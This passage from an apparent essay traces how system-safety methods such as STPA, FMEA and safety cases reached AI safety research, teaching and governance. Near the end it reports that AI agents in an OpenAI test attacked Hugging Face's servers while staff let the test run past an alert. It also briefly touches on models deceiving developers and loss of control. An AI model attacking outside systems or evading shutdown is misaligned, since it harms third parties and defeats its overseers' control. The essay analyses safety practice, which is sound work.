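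Ngo kept his distance from accident research. He wrote that he didn't usually speak of "accident" risks because "deliberate" misbehaviour by an AI is quite different from a standard accident. This is a good objection to FMEA, since a model that deceives its developers may be working very well. It is weaker against STAMP, which Leveson also applied to the Stuxnet attack, where the harm was deliberate.

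### Testing "Concrete Problems" on real failures

While the AI safety courses were taking shape, other scholars were applying system safety to different dangers from AI. Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, relying on accident investigations, lawsuits and press reports. They wrote their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, while both worked at the AI Now Institute at New York University, and first presented it at a workshop in 2020.

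One of the problems is safe exploration, or keeping a system from doing harm while it learns. As examples, Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal crashes, one involving an Uber test car and one a Tesla on Autopilot. In each car, a person could have taken over. Uber's managers could check afterwards what their test drivers had been doing, but they rarely did. AI safety researchers were designing ways for people to supervise and interrupt AI systems. Both companies already had such safeguards, but the safeguards failed because people didn't use them.

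The example for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when frequent checks are too expensive, was IBM's Watson, which was meant to advise doctors on cancer treatment. A cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years. Privacy laws kept Watson from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. The example for the remaining problem, harmful side effects, was a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed customers' private viewing records. The company caused that harm by deciding to share the data, before any AI system had acted.

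Raji and Dobbe concluded from these cases that researchers should study mistakes in ordinary engineering work as well as design flaws, check their list of safety problems against real failures, and consider everyone a system affects instead of asking only whether it does what its designers intended.

Some of Raji and Dobbe's details are questionable. They report that American investigators declared Uber's inadequate safety culture the official cause of the crash. Dobbe's later, more careful chapter explains that the investigators named the test driver's role as the probable cause and listed the company's failings, which they traced to its safety culture, as contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe also link the Watson project's closure to its failure to adapt to a new cancer drug, but they date the drug to 2018, after the 2017 article they cite for the closure.

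These slips don't undermine Raji and Dobbe's main point, since people's failure to use a safeguard clearly mattered in the Uber case. But Raji and Dobbe chose the cases to fit problems already on the list. The cases show that a purely technical list leaves out important causes of harm, but not how often those causes matter more than technical ones.

### Dobbe's lessons for governance

Dobbe's 2022 chapter, which had no study participants, applies seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI, with examples. One is that most serious accidents involving software come from mistaken requirements, because nobody had worked out what the software should do or must never do. Dobbe thinks large language models are especially prone to this because they are so flexible. Another is that blame discourages people from reporting problems, so an organisation should agree on how it will judge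 mistakes before anyone makes one.

He also applies Leveson's account of controllers to the Dutch fraud system. He says the system could affect families' lives but used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not factor in what a false accusation would do to a family. He recommends designing such systems so that people can see an error while they can still reverse it, which in the benefits case would mean finding the mistake before a family had to sell its home.

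Dobbe doubts that probabilities are the best way to think about safety. In a plain-language summary of the chapter, Dobbe advises developers to assume that their AI system will fail and to show that they know how to prevent harm when it does. Hendrycks and Mazeika, by contrast, encouraged researchers to add nines of reliability. Developers can do both but may have to choose where to spend money. If the agency in the table could afford only one of a better model and a faster appeals office, Dobbe would probably choose the appeals office.

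The summary's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the 2021 agenda had also used. Dobbe cites the pressure to compete, as well as a congressional investigation that found concealment inside Boeing, conflicts of interest, and too much company influence over its own oversight. He concludes that safety depends on regulators, auditors and civil society as well as developers. That conclusion fits the example better than the agenda's call for more safety researchers.

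Dobbe acknowledges that it would be naive to expect these methods to transfer easily to AI. All his AI cases are failures, so they can't show that a company using system safety would have avoided such failures.

### Would companies use these methods?

Two interview studies from 2022 asked people in industry about hazard analysis. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight of them for half an hour each. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering for AI. The researchers had expected more people to agree because of their personal connections, and suspected that some were wary of discussing known risks because of legal liability.

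All eight thought it important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that a company tracked. Formal methods were mostly confined to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, people thought hazard analysis took too long, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards because knowing about them might make the company culpable. Staff recorded hazards in spreadsheets they had to update by hand. One team left a designer out of its discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A consultant complained that some organisations did hazard analysis mainly to placate newly hired staff.

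One company gave employees a bonus for reporting a possible failure that later happened. The bonus rewards foresight, but an employee whose warning led colleagues to prevent the failure would apparently get nothing.

The instructor taught fault tree analysis to software students but saw no evidence that they used it in later work. This is relevant to whether teaching can change practice, but it is only one teacher's impression, and Martelaro and colleagues did not follow the students into their jobs. Still, the students had received more specific training in hazard analysis than a lecture on accident models would provide.

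For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022, the same summer that the first students were taking the ML safety course. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked how participants already managed social and ethical risks, then explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using the example of a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, followed by ten minutes of discussion, and the interviewer varied which method came first.

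Participants liked the structure of both methods. They thought FMEA paid too little attention to how people use a product. They valued STPA because it starts with the people involved and what they could lose, but some worried that its diagrams would oversimplify social life. They also described obstacles that a better method would not remove: teams earned recognition for launching products, ethics reviews were sometimes voluntary, and people who found a problem often had no power to fix it. One product manager said both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

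The participants' approval is weak evidence that the methods work. They had no expertise in safety engineering, only two of the 30 were engineers, and all of them already worked on social and ethical risks. Nobody carried out a full analysis, and there was too little time to properly discuss causal scenarios, the last step of STPA. The participants' account of the obstacles is more convincing, because they had experienced these themselves and Martelaro and colleagues had heard similar complaints.

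Rismani and colleagues also describe FMEA's scoring rule incorrectly, with the detection scale reversed. Engineers rate a failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the ratings to get a "risk priority number". Normally, a detection rating of 10 is for the failures that are hardest to detect. In the paper, a higher rating means that people are more likely to notice the failure, so a fault that nobody would notice gets a lower priority. A failure with a severity of 8 and a likelihood of 3 would score 216 if it were easy to detect (9) and only 48 if it were hard to detect (2).

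### Present harms and rare catastrophes

Scholars outside the ML safety community focused mainly on people AI was already harming and on who had the power to stop the harm. Hendrycks and his colleagues concentrated on rare catastrophes and on problems that ML researchers could work on. Both groups drew on Leveson. Dobbe adopted her control structure and her emphasis on management, while the ML safety course adopted her criticism of simple causal chains and then spent most of its time on models.

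Hendrycks and colleagues had warned against expecting older safety methods to carry over to ML, and the interviews by Rismani and colleagues partly support that warning. Participants found it hard to break a model into functions or draw a control structure for it, and they asked how either method would work for a language model with no fixed use.

Dobbe could answer that STPA doesn't require anyone to break the model into parts. In the fraud example, the analyst treated the model as a single box that produced scores and still found several ways to protect families. This works well for a product with one job. A company that releases a general-purpose language model can include its own managers, testers and monitors in the control structure, but the structure will be incomplete because the company can't list everyone who will act on the model's answers.

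They also disagree about evidence. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to test their ideas about safety problems against real cases. Applied strictly, this would rule out work on any catastrophe that has never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly reply that safety rules usually follow disasters, and that some disasters would leave no one alive to write rules. But present failures are the best evidence about organisations. A future model may fail in a way nobody has seen, but the managers who receive the first warning will probably have deadlines and incentives much like today's. Researchers who expect a catastrophe therefore have good reason to study benefits offices and test cars, even if they consider the harms there comparatively small.

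Dobbe also wants vulnerable people to have a say in designing the safeguards. Families would have known about the broken appeals process long before the agency did. They could not have told whether a model was deceiving its developers, and the ML safety course's lectures on monitoring are more useful for that. But the ML safety researchers have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, and their course gave that question little attention.

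The two groups seem to have read little of each other's work. Dobbe's chapter and the two interview studies do not cite Hendrycks, though Dobbe's chapter criticises *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The 2021 agenda and the 2022 guide cite work on accidents and safety engineering, but none by Raji or Dobbe. Timing explains part of this. Dobbe's chapter is dated January 2022, months after the agenda, and the study by Rismani and colleagues came out after the course. But Raji and Dobbe had presented their criticism in 2020, and two of the agenda's four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

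By 2025, at least some authors were reading work from both sides. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Raji and Dobbe's paper, and Leveson's criticism of Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. But the disagreement continued. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) used system safety to respond to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of advanced AI by a large international group of experts.

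## What evidence is there that the teaching shaped researchers?

Evidence that the agendas and the course changed ML research has to rule out other explanations. A citation shows that an author knew of a paper, but not that it changed how they worked. Attendance, which has the fullest public record, shows only that people encountered the ideas. Shared vocabulary is slightly better evidence, unless the words came from somewhere else. A researcher who uses a borrowed method and says where they learned it is much stronger evidence. The strongest would be a study or a safety decision that came out differently because of the teaching.

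### What the first students said

The ML Safety Scholars programme paid students to study machine learning for a summer and take Hendrycks's course near the end. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that more than 450 people applied and the organisers admitted just over 100. Of those admitted, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The graduates came from 14 countries, and half were in the first or second year of a degree that autumn.

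The dropouts mostly gave ordinary reasons, such as illness, family matters or other things they wanted to do. Many students had read that the programme would take 30 to 40 hours a week but assumed this was an exaggeration. Woodside also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which makes completed assignments slightly less reliable evidence of learning.

All 63 graduates answered an anonymous survey, because they had to confirm doing so to receive their last payment. Forty-four of them, or 70 per cent, said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made the problem seem less important. The dropouts did not take this survey. If none of them had come to think AI safety more important, the share among all programme participants would be about 42 per cent.

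These students were also not a representative sample of ML researchers. Ninety per cent of the graduates had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that included many people worried about AI. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29 per cent had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. The organisers had advertised on forums used by people with these interests. Some of the students who later went into safety research would probably have done so without the programme.

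Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend. This is better evidence that the programme changed what students did that summer, because it addresses what would otherwise have happened, which most of the other answers don't do. But it concerns how they spent ten weeks rather than how they later did research.

The survey is even less informative about safety science. Students had read Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and could question speakers including Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of AI safety work. Either could have convinced a student that AI safety mattered, regardless of Leveson's work. Woodside reports what graduates thought of the safety course as a whole, so the results don't distinguish the effect of the lecture on accident models from that of the lectures on trojans or machine ethics.

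Students also spent less time on the safety course than its designers had planned. The deep learning material was so hard that many fell behind, and Woodside estimates that they spent about two weeks on the safety part instead of three. If the time spent on hazard analysis fell in proportion, the earlier estimate of 13 to 17 hours drops to about 9 to 11, including the lecture on black swans.

Woodside thought that exam results and written responses to papers suggested "some grasp" of the safety material. He also found that neither an earlier online ML course nor an AI safety reading group significantly predicted graduates' grades. Perhaps the grades reflected the summer's work more than students' earlier preparation. But the analysis covered only graduates, and students could resubmit failed assignments, which would have hidden some of the differences between them.

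### Where did they go afterwards?

Several students told Woodside that the programme had changed their plans. One was preparing to start an ML safety reading group at a university, and another said the programme had "definitely altered the course of my career". Woodside thought that many students had noticeably accelerated their careers in AI safety. However, he chose the comments that stood out to him, and he was writing too soon after the summer to see much effect on careers. He said the real test would be a survey of what the students were doing, which he planned for the following spring.

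The retrospective therefore contains evidence on intentions but not on careers. A follow-up on careers would need a comparison group, which could come from the roughly 350 applicants the organisers turned away. Some of them must have been nearly as strong as the weakest applicants admitted. If the 30 weakest applicants admitted went into safety research much more often than the 30 strongest rejected, the programme probably had some effect.

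This comparison would still not separate the effect of the lectures from the effects of the stipend, the teaching assistants and having the course on a CV. To test whether students had retained the safety science, a researcher could give both groups a short accident report, without mentioning the course, and ask what the company should change. Students who remembered the lecture should be less likely to blame only the operator's mistake. They might also ask who had known about the fault beforehand and why the information went no further. The test would take an hour and be more informative than asking people whether they had found the course useful.

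The same difficulty applies to the online runs of the course since 2022, which involve more students. Enrolment figures would show how many people the course reached, and a university's adoption of the lectures would show that a teacher outside the Center for AI Safety thought them worth using, but neither would show that a student had changed a research project because of the course.

### A workshop with prizes

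The course's vocabulary is easy to trace up to the autumn of 2022 because its designers and their associates kept using it. The four research areas appeared in the call for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest annual ML conferences. The ML Safety Newsletter listed the workshop's subjects as robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and recommended the course to readers who wanted to know more. The newsletter also used the agenda's definition of systemic safety.

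This shows that the division was useful for organising an event, and that researchers who had never seen the course would have encountered the division there. It is poor evidence that the course influenced researchers, because the same people advertised both the workshop and the course. Authors who wanted a place at the workshop also had a reason to describe their papers in its terms.

According to the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Explanations had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies to reduce it. The organisers believed the workshop was the first at a top ML conference to discuss existential risk explicitly.

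The second set of prizes applied an idea from Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide, that researchers should write down how their work might reduce existential risk. They also fit Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to improve safety culture through prizes and workshops. However, a researcher could meet the stated condition without using an accident model, by citing an argument that AI systems may seek power and explaining how the paper's method would detect power-seeking.

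The prize money also makes the resulting analyses hard to interpret. An ML researcher with a finished paper on anomaly detection could add a page about existential risk for a chance at the prize without having changed the research. Writing the page might still influence the next project, because some people start to think about a subject when asked to write about it. A reader could not tell from the paper whether the analysis had affected the researcher's thinking or had only been added for the prize. The evidence would be more convincing if an author reported dropping an experiment or adding a safety measurement because the analysis had exposed a weakness.

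The x-risk sheet's influence is also unproven. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed the examples in their guide themselves, so those examples show how they wanted people to use the form, but not whether anyone did. Sheets from their students or co-authors would add little. More convincing evidence would be a count of papers that use the sheet, written by researchers who had no connection with the group and were not competing for a prize.

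### Hendrycks's textbook and a third meaning of "systemic safety"

Hendrycks's 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, has separate chapters on safety engineering and complex systems. In the course, the two subjects had shared three lectures, and most of the theory of complex systems had been in forum posts. The expansion shows that Hendrycks still thought the material mattered, but it would be evidence of influence on his readers only if some of them went on to use the chapters in their work.

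The first clear sign of the vocabulary outside Hendrycks's circle is a small one. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a 2025 literature review by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, mentions research on a "lack of systemic safety". They use the term to mean making sure that an AI system is safe in the broader context of its deployment. This is close to what Leveson means by safety, but it differs from the 2021 agenda's research area, in which ML is the tool. At that point they cite a paper by Hendrycks and colleagues on teaching human values to ML models, not the agenda, although the agenda is elsewhere in their references.

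They may have taken the phrase from the agenda and given it the meaning its words more naturally suggest. They also cite Leveson's work, so they could have derived it from "system safety", the older name for her discipline. The phrase alone isn't enough to tell where they got it.

They sorted the literature into eight categories of risk based on an earlier scheme from DeepMind, the Google-owned AI laboratory, rather than into the agenda's four areas. Some of the eight, including adversarial attacks and lack of monitoring, resemble the agenda's areas, but another is unsafe exploration, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed as a problem in 2016, five years before the agenda. A shared earlier source is often enough to explain why two lists of AI risks look alike.

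### An engineer applies STPA to an AI company

Applying a method is better evidence of influence than using a term, because readers can compare the method's steps with their source. The course introduced ML students to STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, so later uses of STPA on AI systems are a natural place to look for the course's influence.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. He took a scenario from another paper, in which a company uses an AI agent to help with its own research but does not know how far it can trust the agent. He listed the losses the company wanted to avoid, then 18 hazards that could lead to them. He then drew the control structure and asked the usual STPA questions about each control action.

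One of the unsafe control actions he identifies is the team in charge shutting the agent down too late. The following year, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert about the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face. His analysis was not much of a prediction, since almost anyone listing what could go wrong with an emergency stop would mention a late one. STPA is more useful at the next stage, where the analyst has to explain why sensible people would hesitate.

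All six losses on Mylius's list fall on the company, including stolen research, fines and damage to its reputation. He notes that a full analysis might consider losses to others, such as harm to national security. STPA identifies only ways that the listed losses could happen, so the choice of losses matters. Dobbe, who wanted vulnerable people to have a say in the design of safeguards, would probably have started with a different list.

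Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. His evidence is one worked example about a hypothetical company. He recommends a better test, in which one or two people at an AI company would apply STPA to a real system, compare their findings with those of the company's existing methods, and track the cost. He thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA in a few weeks. This suggests that a student would still have had much to learn after a single lecture that ended with STAMP.

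### Where did Mylius get the idea?

His 45 references include two handbooks by Leveson, one written with John Thomas, as well as Dobbe's 2022 chapter and a later STPA study by Rismani, Dobbe and a third author. None is by Hendrycks. Thomas also commented on a draft. Someone who had learned about STPA through the course might have cited the course or the 2022 guide, at least for the argument that AI safety needs a systems view.

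A more telling clue is that Mylius uses Leveson's strict definition of a hazard, whereas Hendrycks taught the everyday one. Nothing here suggests that Mylius needed the course to find Leveson's work.

Simon Mylius had little need of the brief introduction to safety engineering that the Hendrycks course gave ML students, because he was already a safety engineer when he learned about AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository's short profile, *Simon Mylius*, describes him as a chartered engineer who led systems engineering teams for more than a decade. In the Future of Life Institute's *Simon Mylius*, he writes that he spent 13 years integrating safety-critical systems for hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles.

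Google had also tried STPA before the course existed. Mylius describes a pilot study that Google published in 2021, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. By Google's own account, fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study was not about AI, but an engineer at an AI company who wanted to try STPA in 2022 could have learned about it from Google or from Leveson's public handbook.

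The course may have had an effect despite the missing citation. Mylius may have heard about it from colleagues. The course also contributed to the growing interest in AI safety, which may have made his project easier to fund. Other people who heard the accident models lecture may use Leveson's questions at work without publishing anything. These effects are only possibilities, while the links to Leveson, Thomas and Dobbe appear in the text.

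### How safety cases reached AI governance

Mylius did his project during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and he cites colleagues there who had been borrowing from dangerous industries for some time. In 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed risk-assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries and considered their use by companies trying to build AGI. The next year they helped write a paper on safety cases.

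In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as a report that gives a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. They note that such reports are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and think safety cases could help with both self-regulation by companies and regulation by governments. Marie Buhl later commented on Mylius's draft.

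Safety cases and STPA can work together. A safety case might begin with the claim that a model is safe to release for some purpose. It then divides this claim into smaller ones, one for each loss that must not happen, and lists the hazards that could cause each loss and what prevents each hazard. Mylius shows how STPA could supply the lower levels of the case, where developers would have to address every unsafe control action and its possible causes with evidence. If an incident later shows that an assumption was false, the developers can see which claims depended on it.

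This would be much stricter than the x-risk sheet, on which a researcher can list a benefit without evidence. But the two serve different people. A company preparing a release can collect evidence about its own staff and software, while an academic with a new training method usually cannot know who will use it.

Influence is better documented in the series of papers from Koessler and Schuett to Buhl and then Mylius than in any case from the course. These researchers cite one another, comment on one another's drafts and have worked at the same centre. Hendrycks and Woodside hoped to change what ML researchers valued, whereas the governance researchers wanted to know what a company should have to show before releasing a model. Aviation and nuclear power were obvious places to look for an answer.

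Safety-science ideas also reached AI research through the British government. The essay *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control* borrows the title of Leveson's book and applies systems thinking to the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. In 2024, its author worked on models of this risk at the government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. The author argues that loss of control is easy to understand in the abstract but hard to analyse, and that thinking in terms of systems and control makes it easier to handle. Hendrycks and Woodside had made a similar case for systems theory two years earlier. But both drew on the same body of ideas, so their arguments would likely be similar whether or not the essay's author had read Hendrycks and Woodside.

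### Have AI companies adopted the methods?

AI companies' safety documents are a good place to look for signs that the teaching changed how they work. By 2025, all the frontier AI companies had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Mylius examined how several of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, said they identified hazards. The companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but did not describe a systematic method in any detail.

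Experts in a workshop tend to think of the dangers they already know, and without a systematic method nobody can easily check what they left out. A workshop can still find important hazards, and a company may use better methods than it publishes. Mylius writes in his Future of Life Institute profile that STPA, safety cases and incident investigation are "largely absent from frontier AI development".

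Others have made similar complaints. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whose many authors come from universities, standards groups and AI policy organisations, finds that safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management. It adds that companies cannot simply adopt existing AI standards, because most of them predate general-purpose models and assume a system with a narrow job. A blunter forum post, *The gap between systems safety engineering and AI safety*, calls for legal accountability for people who make safety-critical decisions and complains that AI developers rely on benchmarks, adversarial testing and "increasingly optimistic blog posts".

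All these critics favour the methods they find missing, and some would benefit professionally if companies adopted them, so they have a motive to emphasise the gap. But companies could answer this criticism by publishing their hazard analyses. Judging by their 2025 frameworks, three years of teaching ML students about accident models had not made systematic hazard analysis a normal part of how frontier companies account for their safety.

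This is a demanding standard for a course whose first students were mostly undergraduates. A second-year undergraduate in autumn 2022 might have graduated in 2025, and would not have been writing a company's safety policy by then. The teaching could also have reached companies in ways that would not appear in a safety framework, such as an engineer asking in a meeting whether two safeguards depend on the same measurement.

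### What did the field publish?

Hendrycks and his colleagues wanted to change ML research as well as companies, and published papers are easier to count than conversations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is the most systematic survey of those papers available for the period.

They searched two large academic databases on 1 November 2023 for work on AI or ML that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following references from 11 influential ones. They read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts of the papers that remained, and kept 383. They excluded papers that did not focus on AI, did not give safe AI as a clear motivation, or applied only to one narrow field.

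They then recorded which risks each paper addressed. Some papers addressed more than one, so the 383 papers produced 475 entries. The percentages in their chart are shares of those entries, and the last column below gives the corresponding shares of papers.

| Risk | Papers | Share of entries | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | 23.2% | 28.7% |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | 15.2% | 18.8% |
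| System misspecification | 66 | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Changing conditions | 47 | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | 4.2% | 5.2% |

No category is about management, competition or safety culture. "Lack of control enforcement", a name that resembles Leveson's terminology, mostly covers AI systems whose goals do not match what people want. It also includes work on a system's broader setting, but the table does not show how much.

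The methods were also mainly technical. Thirty per cent of the papers developed algorithms and tested them on data, and another 22 per cent trained simulated agents. Only 21 papers, about 5 per cent, proposed ways to design systems. This group is the closest to hazard analysis because it includes methods for working out safety requirements. Just seven papers tested a system in the real world.

The search terms partly explain this pattern. A search for "robust" returns many papers on classifiers that tolerate noisy data, the largest category in the table. The search also left out most work that had not been peer reviewed, as well as discussions on the online forums where Hendrycks, Woodside and their readers were most active.

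The dates are a bigger obstacle to using the review as evidence about the course. Hendrycks released his lectures in August 2022, and the search took place less than 15 months later. A student who changed direction because of the lectures would have had to learn the field, do the research and get it through peer review in that time. The review is better treated as a baseline for the course, to be compared with a similar search today.

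Interest was also growing before the course or the agenda could have contributed. The review's yearly count rose from 21 in 2018 to 41 in 2019 and 61 in 2020, the year before the agenda. It was 65 in 2021, 104 in 2022 and 117 in the first ten months of 2023. The agenda might have encouraged some of the later growth, but the spread of deep learning into everyday products would have too, and the totals do not separate the two effects.

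In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues instead that the review shows AI safety is best seen as the newest branch of a long engineering tradition. About two thirds of the papers reviewed proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk, and very few dealt explicitly with human extinction. The review itself compares research on agents that must respect constraints to control theory, and research on noisy data to reliability engineering.

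These comparisons make sense as descriptions of the problems, but they do not show that the researchers had learned anything from aviation or nuclear power. An ML researcher can want a classifier to tolerate bad data without knowing anything about nuclear safety. The comparisons also include little about how an organisation finds out that its picture of a system is wrong, which Leveson or Rasmussen would have considered most important. Kasirzadeh's proposals suggest that much of the borrowing had yet to happen. In 2025 she was still asking for a confidential database of AI near misses, like the one in aviation, and for independent groups to audit models and check developers' claims about them.

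### Accidents as teachers

The clearest recent changes in company practice are OpenAI's new rules on escalating alerts and stopping tests, which it wrote after an accident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. The rules are consistent with Weick and Sutcliffe's advice to take small signs of failure seriously and give authority to the people closest to them.

The new rules would also occur to almost any competent manager who had just watched a test continue for two weeks after an alert. The attack on another company's servers, and the government and press attention that followed, are enough to explain the rules, and a lecture from four years earlier adds little to that explanation.

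The course might still have helped in ways that aren't visible in the rules. A former student could have been among the staff who noticed the agents' messages in May, or could have helped draft the rules afterwards. Historians of safety have sometimes been able to trace such influences because investigators interviewed the people involved and published what they said. OpenAI's account includes so little of its employees' reasoning that nobody outside the company can tell what they had read or who had taught them.
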